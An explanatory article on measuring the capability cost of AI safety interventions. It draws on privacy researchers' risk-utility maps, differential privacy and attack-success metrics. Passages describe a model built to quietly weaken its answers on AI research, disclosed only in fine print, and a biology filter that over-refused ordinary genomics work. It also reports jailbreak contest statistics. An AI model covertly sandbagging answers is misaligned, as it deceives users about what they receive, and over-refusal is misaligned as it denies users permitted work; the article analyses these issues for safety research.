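# Measuring what AI safety interventions cost: frontiers of safety and usefulness, with methods from privacy research

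## What does it mean for a safety intervention to cost capability?

A safety intervention is any change that developers make to an AI model's data, training or deployment to reduce harm. Most interventions also involve some loss. The model may lose a skill, refuse harmless questions, use more computing power or reach users later. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. It is hard to measure, partly because the term covers several different losses, and partly because a developer can learn very little from the size of a loss until someone has also measured the harm that the intervention prevented.

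Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has a biology filter made up of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous material. When a classifier flags something, the request goes to an older and less capable Claude model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch the filter blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests showed Fable 5 could give someone building a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, and that such a person's requests can look like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. So Anthropic made the filter broad and accepted many false positives, meaning harmless requests that the filter blocks.

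Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used genomics program called salmon, ran into the filter on release day. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking for help rewriting salmon in another programming language. The filter immediately flagged the request and offered a weaker model instead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that other users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

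### The main kinds of intervention

A filter runs outside the model and leaves it unchanged. An input filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

Safety training changes the model itself. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on the behaviour they want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is also the usual source of refusals, where the model declines a request in its own words, without a filter.

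Developers can also intervene earlier by removing documents from the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to remove text about AI systems. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of their main training data. Unlearning aims for a similar result by trying to erase particular knowledge from a model that already has it.

Monitoring of written reasoning applies to models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents such a model's output as a pair, with reasoning T and answer A. A monitor reads T for signs of trouble that A alone would not show. Monitoring works only to the extent that T reflects how the model arrived at A, a property researchers call faithfulness.

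### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to another researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and having it be competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

Yudkowsky's own earlier version was about time. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a 2017 page on a wiki about AI alignment, proposed that a careful project would need at least 50% longer, or two years longer, than a rival that cut every corner but had the same ideas and similar hardware. Later usage is broader. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, covers developer time, compute and performance, and describes the two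 extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With a maximal tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. Christiano saw two ways to deal with anything in between: persuade the people building AI to accept the tax, or reduce it.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) tested whether aligning a language model makes it less capable. They compared the same models with and without a prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On coding problems, the prompt made small models worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, so the alignment tax on that test was negative for the large models. A prompt is among the mildest interventions, though, because it doesn't change the model's weights. In *Training language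 models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, and found losses on some standard benchmarks. They wanted a method without a tax because a tax gives people a reason to choose models that are more capable but less aligned.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the concept into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). There is a performance tax on a capability when the aligned model scores lower on it than the original model did. This tax has no single value, because one model can have a tax on translation, none on coding and a negative one on following instructions. Development taxes are the researchers, compute and human raters that alignment requires. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Time-to-deployment taxes are the time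 needed to align a trained model, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and perhaps three by late 2022.

How much each kind of tax matters depends on how the AI system is used. Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a less careful rival. When AI systems do alignment research, the same tax may hardly matter. If the research needed for each new model would cost 1% of its development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could well afford. A long delay, however, could leave alignment research behind the systems it is supposed to make safe.

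None of this amounts to a mathematical definition, as Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, points out. In practice researchers mostly subtract the benchmark score after alignment from the score before. Young proposes something more exact. Suppose that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal activations. Let $v^*$ be the safety direction, with length one, and let $P_C$ be the projection onto the subspace that the capability directions span. The tax rate is then

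$$\tau = \lVert P_C v^* \rVert^2,$$

a number between 0 and 1. At 0, developers can push the model towards safety without touching any capability. At 1, safety lies wholly inside the capability subspace, and no push towards it leaves every capability as it was. The definition stands or falls with the assumption that safety and capability really are directions of this kind. It also covers only what happens inside the model, so it has nothing to offer on Patro's blocked request.

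### Five costs under one name

It helps to keep five costs apart, because different interventions cause them and different people pay them.

*Lost ability* means that the model can no longer do a task, however the user asks. For example, an Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company had limited some of the AI research skills of a newer model, Fable 5.2, during training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). These skills included work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Relaxing a filter will not restore a skill that training has weakened.

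*Lost fidelity* means that the model behaves differently from the original, even if it scores just as well. One way to measure it is KL divergence, which here quantifies how far the model's probability distribution over possible answers has moved from the original's. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) studies a version of this problem, using 29,568 samples, each linking a scenario, a value and an action, to track how interventions aimed at one value changed four language models' other values. Interventions with similar gains on the target value could shift the others in markedly different ways, which a mathematics benchmark would not detect. Such a shift is a cost only if someone wanted the original behaviour, and often nobody wants the behaviour of a raw model that has only learned to predict internet text.

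*Over-refusal* is refusing or hedging on a harmless request. The model still has the ability but the user can't get at it, which is why Anthropic could restore much of it in August by changing the classifier. A fallback is a milder form because the user still gets an answer, though it is a worse one and the user may not know that. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters redirected people openly, but that Anthropic had also built the model to quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. The company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document. A user can't tell a quietly weakened answer from lost ability, and an outside tester could easily record it as lost ability.

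Recovering lost performance sometimes takes *extra compute*, and Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by how much. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original, it uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. Leike's post also gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but the correct figure is 30%, because nine tasks in ten use the usual amount of compute and one uses four times as much, for an average of 1.3 times the usual amount. Filters also use compute on every request they check, harmful or not.

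*Delay* is the cost Anthropic was trying to avoid with Fable 5. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have put off general access by weeks or months, so the company launched with a crude filter and accepted over-refusal of biology questions instead. Someone who counted only delay would have missed the over-refusal and concluded that the biology safeguards cost almost nothing, which Patro would have disputed.

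### Baseline, operating point, frontier

The capability cost of a safety intervention is measured against a baseline, the model or situation without the intervention. This baseline is easy to get wrong. When outside evaluators ran Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool, flagged prompts went automatically to the older Opus 4.8. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, as DeepLearning.AI explained in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so an evaluator who did not search the logs got a score for a mixture of two models. That score is a reasonable estimate of what a customer receives, but using it as the unfiltered baseline for Fable 5 would understate the filter's cost, because some of the answers came from Opus 4.8.

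The table below illustrates the other terms with invented figures. Testers apply each intervention on its own to the same model, then send the model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Option | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention (baseline) | 60 | 95 |
| Safety training | 30 | 92 |
| Data removal | 35 | 88 |
| Input filter | 10 | 80 |
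| Output filter | 10 | 74 |

The middle column shows residual risk, the harm that remains possible or likely after the intervention, and the right-hand column shows usefulness. Each row is an operating point, the pair of values that one setting of one intervention produces. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Safety training dominates data removal because it leaves less risk and more usefulness. The input filter dominates the output filter because it leaves the same risk and more usefulness. The remaining rows are the baseline, safety training and the input filter. They form the frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, which is the set of operating points that no available option dominates. Choosing among those three requires judging how much usefulness a given reduction in harm is worth, which can't be read from the table.

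The costs in the table also depend on the baseline. Compared with the raw model, the input filter results in 15 fewer harmless answers and 50 fewer harmful ones. A company thinking of replacing safety training with the filter should use the safety training row as its baseline. Compared with that row, the filter results in 12 fewer harmless answers and 20 fewer harmful ones.

Most interventions have a strength parameter, a setting that makes them stricter or looser. For a filter, it is the level of suspicion above which the filter blocks a request. Loosening the input filter might move it to 20 harmful and 87 harmless answers, a new operating point that also lies on the frontier. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), the parameter is λ, which sets how strongly an added component pushes a model towards aligned answers. Increasing λ from 0 to 2 raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B,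 a small open model, on a test of truthfulness from 56.37 to 61.05, but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 82.22 to 65.50. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the same change raised the truthfulness score more, from 54.29 to 61.07, and lowered the mathematics score by about two points. The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for Llama but hard to reconcile with Qwen's drop of nearly 17 points. It reports results at only two settings, too few to show how the scores change between them.

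Anthropic's August update probably combined two changes, since Anthropic described both a shifted boundary and an improved classifier. Loosening a threshold lets through more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones. A classifier that better distinguishes the two can let through more harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones, which moves the frontier itself. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed, because it counts fallbacks, and the announcement gives no matching figure for dangerous requests that now get through. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

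Tice and colleagues reported both the safety gain and the capability loss. Their unmodified model chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios. Removing text about AI from the training data reduced that to 31%, and adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. Their interventions lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points, a loss they call a "safety tax". Losing four points would not be worthwhile if misaligned choices fell only from 45% to 44%, but it seems worthwhile for a fall to 9%. That judgment relies on the large assumption that a fairly small model's answers to two-option questions are informative about how larger systems behave in use.

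Statistical agencies faced this problem long before AI developers did. Detailed census records are useful to researchers, but the detail can also let someone identify a neighbour. A census office can group ages into bands, swap records between households or add random noise, and each method protects people by making the data less accurate. The amount of noise is a strength parameter, the raw file is the baseline, and each release is an operating point. Statisticians plot these points on an R-U map, with disclosure risk on one axis and data utility on the other. The office can't choose a release by lost utility alone, because the raw file always loses the least. Similarly, a model may have the lowest alignment tax because nobody has tried to make it safe.

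## How do privacy researchers chart disclosure risk against usefulness?

Before a statistical agency publishes survey records, it removes names, addresses and identity numbers. This seldom protects people well enough, because marketing databases and voter lists name many of the same people, and anyone can match them to the survey records on details such as age and place of residence. Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001), in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, call someone who does this a data snooper. A snooper has legitimate access to the published file but uses it to learn about particular people. To make this harder, the agency distorts the records before release, and an R-U map helps it decide how much to distort them.

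### Drawing the map

The agency first decides how to measure disclosure risk, R, and data utility, U. It then runs its distortion method at a range of strengths and plots R against U at each one to produce a curve. A second method gives a second curve on the same chart.

Duncan and colleagues drew their first map from an experiment that the statisticians Kim and Winkler had run on the 1993 Annual Housing Survey, a file of 64,998 records. Kim and Winkler added random noise to figures such as income and home value, multiplying every variance by 1 + λ², where λ² is the strength parameter. At λ² = 0.1, the noise has a tenth of the variance of the original figures. They picked out 771 records with unusual combinations of other details, such as region and year of construction, and used matching software to look for them in the noisy file. R is the share of the 771 that the software matched correctly.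 Duncan and colleagues assumed a user who wants to estimate an average and set U at 1/(1 + λ²), which is proportional to the precision of that estimate and equals 1 when there is no noise.

Kim and Winkler raised λ² in steps from 0.0049 to 0.2333 and then jumped to 9. The software found 126 of the 771 records (16%) at the weakest setting, 85 at 0.2333 and 82 at 9. Over that last jump U fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the agency would have given up most of the file's usefulness to protect three more households. Duncan and colleagues conclude that there is little value in raising λ² beyond about 0.2. The counts would support stopping earlier, since raising λ² to 0.03 achieved about 60% of the total reduction, leaving 99 matches, with a 3% loss of utility.

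The curve flattens because stronger noise can't protect some records. Most of the households that the software could still find under extreme noise had blanks in their income, tax and mortgage fields, or values at the survey's upper or lower reporting limits, and Kim and Winkler's method left both unchanged. An agency would need a different method for those households, such as swapping their values with those of similar households.

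An ordinary snooper would probably do worse than the software. The software had the original file to match against, which no outsider would have, and the 771 targets were unusual and so presumably easier to find.

### Adding noise to one variable

In simple cases the agency can calculate the curve without an experiment. Suppose it holds one figure, such as income, for each of $n$ people drawn from a population with mean μ and variance σ². It adds independent noise with mean zero and variance λ² to each figure and publishes the results. A legitimate user estimates μ by averaging the published figures. The expected squared error of that average is (σ² + λ²)/n, and Duncan and colleagues define utility as its reciprocal:

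$$U = \frac{n}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

They define risk in the same way, as the reciprocal of the expected squared error when the snooper guesses one person's true figure. The error depends on what the snooper knows. The snooper may know only that the target belongs to the population, know that the target is in the file, or be able to find the target's own record.

A snooper who can find the record takes the published figure as the guess. That guess is wrong by exactly the noise that the agency added, so its expected squared error is λ² and

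$$R = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}.$$

Without noise, R is infinite. A snooper who can't find the record has to fall back on something like the average of the whole file. If the target's true figure is one standard deviation from the mean, the risk is then

$$R = \frac{n}{(n+1)\sigma^2 + \lambda^2},$$

whether or not the snooper knows that the target is in the file.

Duncan and colleagues work through an example with n = 200, σ² = 1 and a risk ceiling of 5. This ceiling means that the snooper's expected squared error must be at least 0.2, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.45 standard deviations. If the snooper can find the record, the risk is 1/λ², so λ² must be at least 0.2. They use 0.21, which gives a risk of about 4.8 and a utility of 200/1.21, or about 165. The undistorted file has a utility of 200, so protection reduces utility by about 17%.

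If the snooper can't find the record, the risk is 200/201 even with no noise. That is far below the ceiling, so the agency can publish the original figures and keep the full utility of 200. The loss of utility in this example therefore comes entirely from assuming that the snooper can find the record, which makes measures that hide the record valuable. One such measure is to publish only a sample of the population, because a record that matches the target perfectly may then belong to somebody else. Shlomo (2010), in *Releasing Microdata*, gives the chance that such a match is correct as one divided by the number of people in the population who share the identifying details. If two people share them, the chance is one half, even if only one record in the file has those details.

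### What the snooper knows

Being able to find the record isn't the only useful thing a snooper can know. Duncan and colleagues also consider one who knows that the target is at the 99th percentile of the population, perhaps because the target is famously rich. This snooper takes the figure at the 99th percentile of the noisy file as the guess. If both the data and the noise follow a normal distribution, the expected squared error is approximately

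$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,\varphi(z_p)^2}(\sigma^2+\lambda^2) + z_p^2\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}-\sigma\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is 0.99, $z_p$ is the matching percentile of the standard normal distribution (about 2.33) and φ is that distribution's density. The first term is sampling error. The second is a bias, which arises because noise spreads the published figures out and pushes the 99th percentile upwards.

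The table gives the results of these formulas for n = 200 and σ² = 1.

| Noise variance λ² | Utility | Risk if the snooper can only use the average | Risk if the snooper uses the target's record | Risk if the snooper uses the 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 1.0 | infinite | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 182 | 1.0 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 0.21 | 165 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
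| 3 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the worked example, noise of λ² = 0.21 was just enough, but it leaves a risk of 7.2 from the snooper who knows the percentile. Reducing that risk below 5 requires a λ² of about 0.30, which lowers utility to about 153. Under heavy noise, the plain average becomes more useful to a snooper than the percentile. Once λ² passes about 1, every snooper does best to use the average, so more noise hardly reduces risk but continues to reduce utility.

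Snoopers can also guess more accurately than these formulas assume. Suppose λ² = 0.21 and a snooper who has found the record knows roughly how much noise the agency added. The snooper can then combine the published figure, with a weight of 0.83, and the file's average, with a weight of 0.17. This lowers the expected squared error for a typical target from 0.21 to about 0.17 and raises the risk to 5.8, which is over the ceiling again.

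Where the formulas don't fit the data, the agency can run simulations. Duncan and colleagues did this with the household incomes of part-time private school teachers from a US government survey. They added noise, replaced negative incomes with zero, and generated 200 noisy files at each noise strength. They set a ceiling on disclosure risk, under which the snooper had to be wrong by about $5,000 or more. For a snooper seeking the highest income in the file, noise with 12% of the data's variance met this limit and kept 89% of the utility. No amount of noise met it for the lowest income, which was only $2,000. Because the published figures couldn't go below zero, a snooper who guessed the lowest published figure would hardly ever be wrong by more than $2,000.

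Duncan and colleagues used the same data to compare two methods. One added noise of the same variance to every income, and the other doubled the variance for incomes above $35,000. Against a snooper who knew that the target was at the 99th percentile, the second method preserved more utility while meeting the risk ceiling. This result holds only for that snooper, and they caution that an agency shouldn't choose a method from a single map.

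Utility also depends on what the user wants to do. A follow-up, *Database Security and Confidentiality* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2004), considers users who estimate how strongly one variable depends on another. If the agency adds noise to both variables, and the noise has the same correlations as the data, the estimated slope is as accurate as it would be from the original file. If the agency adds noise only to the explanatory variable, the estimated slope is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ²). At λ² = 0.21, the effect looks about 17% weaker than it is, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. One file can therefore have several values of U, and an agency that plots only one is choosing which users' work to count. This may be partly why *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2011) recommends such charts as a guide to thinking about disclosure but not as a sound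 basis for action.

### Differential privacy

Every value of R so far rests on a guess about the snooper. Differential privacy is a guarantee that needs no such guess. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper, define it for any procedure $M$ that takes in a dataset and produces a partly random output. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

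$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

The strength parameter is ε, and smaller values are stricter. Including a person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 at ε = 1. At ε = 0 the output can't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless.

A noisy count is the simplest example. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. It takes the true count and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at $y$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|y|}$. Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most 1, which changes the density of the published count at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1, however many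 patients there are. An error of 14 hardly matters to a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. For statistics other than counts, the hospital scales the noise to the largest change that one person could cause.

The guarantee holds whatever the snooper already knows or finds out later. The ε values of separate releases also add up. If two hospitals with some of the same patients each publish a statistic at ε = 0.1, the two statistics together are differentially private at ε = 0.2. An agency can therefore set a total for ε and use it up question by question.

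A snooper can learn a lot about a person even when ε is small. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom the snooper knows to be a smoker. If a differentially private study showed that smoking and lung disease are linked, the snooper would conclude that Alice is at high risk. The snooper would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study, so differential privacy doesn't count it as a loss of privacy. But the study would raise R on an R-U map if R measured how well the snooper can guess Alice's health.

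Two procedures with the same ε can also differ greatly in usefulness. In randomised response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, each person flips their yes-or-no answer with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ before handing it over, and the analyst corrects the total for the flips. With 10,000 people and ε = 1, the corrected total has a standard deviation of about 96, compared with 1.4 for the noisy count. If ε stands for risk, the noisy count dominates. However, only the noisy count requires people to trust someone with their true answers, and a chart with axes only for risk and usefulness doesn't show that difference.

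The definition also rules out methods that protect people only on average. Suppose an agency publishes each record intact with probability 1 in 1,000 and withholds the rest. Each person's chance of exposure is small, but about 65 people in a file the size of the housing survey would lose their privacy completely. No finite ε allows this, because a person's record can't appear in the output if that person isn't in the data. Dwork and colleagues call such a scheme a lottery and reject it.

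Organisations still have to choose ε. In March 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, finalised guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy. Gary Howarth, one of the scientists who wrote them, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

### The dispute over anonymised records

Some users want individual records with true values, which a noisy count can't provide. In the 2000s many researchers worked on methods that blur the details a snooper might use to identify someone but leave the sensitive values intact. The best known is k-anonymity, which blurs age, sex and similar details until at least k records share each combination that appears in the file.

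Brickell and Shmatikov (2008), in *The Cost of Privacy*, asked whether such methods are any better than simply leaving out the identifying details or the sensitive column, which they call trivial sanitisation. They used the trivially sanitised file as the baseline for both privacy and utility. They measured privacy loss as the increase in an attacker's accuracy at guessing a person's sensitive value, and utility gain as the increase in a researcher's accuracy at predicting some attribute with machine learning. Both were in percentage points, so they could be compared directly.

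One of Brickell and Shmatikov's tests used a standard dataset of 45,222 people, with age, sex and race as the identifying details and occupation as the sensitive value. An attacker who saw only the overall mix of occupations guessed right 13.3% of the time. Seeing the raw file raised this by 10.3 points. With k-anonymity, the attacker still gained 9.6 points at k = 10 and 8.9 at k = 1,000. A stricter method, which requires people who share the same identifying details to have a varied mix of occupations, cut the gain to 4.0 points at one setting, but eliminated it only by removing the identifying details. The researcher's accuracy rose little or even fell. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that "even modest privacy gains require almost complete destruction of the data-mining utility".

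They did not think this was always true. They constructed an artificial table from coin flips in which hiding one column removed all the disclosure risk without making the table less useful to the researcher. This works because the researcher doesn't need the column that reveals the sensitive value. They doubted that real data often has this structure.

Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, replied that nobody should subtract one of these quantities from the other. They argued, among other things, that the researcher in these tests could use columns the attacker didn't know about, and so started from a much better position, with less left to gain. The published figures support this point. When the task was to predict occupation, the researcher already scored about 30% on the trivially sanitised file and only about 32% on the raw one. Releasing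 the raw file would therefore have gained the researcher about 2 points and the attacker 10. When the task was to predict marital status, the researcher scored only 0.2 points higher on the raw file than on the best trivial version, so no method could have shown a worthwhile gain.

The deeper objection is that privacy must be protected for each person separately, while utility adds up over everything that anyone learns from the data. Protecting everyone else especially well doesn't make up for exposing one person, so privacy loss has to be measured as the worst case over individuals. Brickell and Shmatikov used an average, which if anything understated the danger. Utility, by contrast, can come from many small findings that are together worth a lot, and people who were never in the dataset benefit from them too.

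The same information can also affect privacy and usefulness very differently. Li and Li imagine data showing that half the people near a small town get cancer. This could make insurance harder to buy there, but it could also lead someone to find and remove a source of pollution. If the data instead shows that one person has a 50% chance of having cancer, because one of the two records that could be theirs lists it, that person still loses privacy and researchers learn nothing useful. The town is a harder case than Li and Li allow. They count the residents' trouble with insurers as a loss of privacy, but differential privacy mostly would not, for the same reason as with Alice.

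They also argue that the two losses need different baselines. Privacy loss should be measured from the trivially sanitised file, which reveals nothing about any individual beyond the overall distribution. Utility loss should be measured from the original data, because only correct information is useful. When utility is an accuracy score, the choice of baseline makes little difference, because it moves every point on the chart by the same amount and can't change which option dominates which. The choice matters when utility is a distance between distributions. Suppose 10% of all the people in a file work in sales, but only 5% of the women over 40 do, and the blurred file gives a figure of 20% for those women. That figure is further from the trivial baseline of 10%, which could look like a gain in information, but it is also further from the truth.

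False information can still hurt the person it is about. In the housing experiment, the software made between 52 and 55 wrong matches at every level of noise. At the strongest setting, it made 54 wrong matches and 82 correct ones, but R included only the correct ones. A snooper who acted on every match would have attributed other people's finances to 54 households.

### The efficient frontier

Li and Li replace subtraction with a chart from portfolio theory, the branch of finance that studies how to combine investments. An investor plots each possible portfolio's expected return against its risk, usually measured as the volatility of its returns. Investors differ on how much extra return would justify extra volatility, but any of them can discard a dominated portfolio. The remaining portfolios form the efficient frontier, which is the same idea as the frontier of operating points and needs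 no common unit for risk and return.

To measure the two losses, Li and Li use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, written JS, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint:

$$P_{\text{loss}} = \max_t\, JS(Q, P_t), \qquad U_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} JS(P_y, \bar P_y).$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution of occupations in the whole file, and $P_t$ is the distribution among the records that could belong to person $t$. $Y$ is the set of groups that each make up at least 5% of the file, such as men over 40. For each group, $P_y$ is the true distribution of occupations and $\bar P_y$ is the user's estimate from the anonymised data. The first formula takes a maximum because privacy is owed to each individual, while the second takes an average because usefulness adds up across groups.

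Li and Li tested four anonymisation methods on the dataset that Brickell and Shmatikov had used. The best was t-closeness, which keeps the mix of occupations in each group of matching records close to the mix in the whole file. That is almost the same as keeping $P_{\text{loss}}$ low, and Li and Li, who had helped to invent t-closeness, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure both, so t-closeness did best partly because of how they set up the test. They acknowledge that other measures could give a different chart.

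Removing all the identifying details, the most destructive option, gives a utility loss of only 0.05 on this scale. The losses from anonymisation were below 0.04 in every case and below 0.02 in many, so the anonymised files were more useful than the trivial one, but the difference was smaller than it looks from the raw numbers. At k = 5,000, k-anonymity had a loss of 0.029, more than half the loss from removing everything. Li and Li had also chosen to test statistics about large groups, which blurring damages relatively little, whereas Brickell and Shmatikov had chosen prediction, which is close to what the attacker does. The finding that k-anonymity barely hindered the attacker still holds, but the broader claim that privacy destroys utility does not, because it depended on which use of the data the researchers tested.

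Li and Li come close to stating one limit of the comparison with finance. An investor who accepts more risk for more return bears the risk and receives the return. But when an agency moves along its frontier towards more useful data, the people whose records are in the file bear the added risk, and most of the benefit goes to others.

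## What should the two axes measure when the subject is AI safety?

On a statistical agency's map, R stands for how much a snooper could learn about someone in the file. AI safety has no single harm of that kind. A model might help a stranger make a poison, or it might delete someone's files while cleaning up a disk, and a test for one is a poor measure of the other. Usefulness is no simpler to measure, because a model's exam scores can stay the same while its behavior changes considerably. The choice of measure for each axis can therefore decide which intervention looks best.

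### Attack success rate

The most common measure of residual risk is the attack success rate. Testers send the model requests written to get harmful answers, and a person or another AI model judges each answer. The rate is the share of attacks that worked, so it depends heavily on what the testers count as one attack.

The success rate of attacks on AI models depends on whether one counts messages, attackers or models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran a public contest in breaking them from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an online record of its safety tests, 157,308 of the contestants' 5.7 million messages worked (2.8%), and 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants (26%) broke a model at least once. Contestants broke every ranked model, with success rates per message ranging from 0.3% for the hardest to 11.4% for the easiest. Zou (2025), in *Current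 State of AI Agent Security*, reported a similar contrast in the company's earlier contests, with one violation in every 25 chats but successful attacks on all 50 AI agents tested.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fails in 1.4% of single attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a success rate of $p$ would succeed at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

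$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 50 attempts, the formula gives 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. But attempts aren't really independent. The average contestant in November sent more than 1,200 messages, and three quarters of contestants never succeeded, which would be almost impossible if every message had a 2.8% chance. Skilled attackers learn from each failure, while unskilled ones may send the same hopeless idea a thousand times, so the formula can't replace a test with 50 attempts.

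*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report it. It also warns that attack success depends on the judge and on the threat model, meaning what the testers assume an attacker knows and can do. Two published rates can't go on the same chart if they differ in the number of attempts, the judge or the threat model.

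### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let $q(a)$ be the share of attacks that are of kind $a$, and $p(a)$ the chance that this kind of attack works. Then

$$R_{\text{average}} = \sum_a q(a)\,p(a), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \max_a p(a).$$

Average risk and worst-case risk can rank interventions in opposite orders. Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, all equally common. Filter A lets each kind through 2% of the time. Filter B always stops 99 of them and never stops the hundredth. Filter B has the lower average risk (1% against 2%) but the higher worst-case risk (100% against 2%). If somebody posts the hundredth attack online and every attacker switches to it, Filter B's average risk also rises to 100%. Zou reports that 15–50% of attacks also work on models other than the one they were written for.

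Filter A has a weakness too, because a patient attacker has an even chance of getting through within about 35 tries. The developer can guard against this by closing an account after a few suspicious requests, but that does nothing against an attack that works the first time.

Li and Li took the maximum over individuals because each person in a file has a separate claim to privacy. The reason to use the maximum for AI is that attackers choose their own attacks, and for some harms one success is enough. A single complete set of instructions for a weapon could do most of the damage that a thousand copies would. For insults or spam, the damage grows roughly in line with the number of bad answers, so the average multiplied by the volume of use is a better guide. A developer who reports only one of the two figures is in effect choosing which kind of harm the chart measures.

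### Added harm

An attack can succeed and leave the world no more dangerous, because the answer is in any chemistry textbook. Added harm counts only the difference that the model makes:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{with the model}) - \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{without it}).$$

A person without the AI model still has search engines, books and other AI models. Differential privacy relies on the same kind of with-and-without comparison, as in the example of Alice and the smoking study.

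Attack success rate can overstate or understate the harm a model adds. The rate is high for a model that recites a textbook, even though this adds little harm. A model may also add a great deal of harm by helping with what looks like ordinary vaccine research, without anyone noticing an attack. Anthropic gave this as its reason for making Fable 5's biology filter so broad.

Measuring Δ properly requires an experiment in which some people work with the model and others only with the alternatives. Researchers can't let participants carry out the real harm, so they have to use stand-in tasks, and the result then depends on how well success at those tasks predicts success at causing the harm.

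If five companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no harm because the other four are available, even though the five together may have added a lot. Δ is a reasonable measure of what one company's decision changes, provided the company names the alternatives it has counted. A government worried about total harm would have to compare the present situation with one in which none of the five models exists.

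### What the test attacker knows

The measured risk of an AI system depends on what the attacker knows, as it does for a data file with added noise. Testing against a weak attacker makes an intervention look better than it is.

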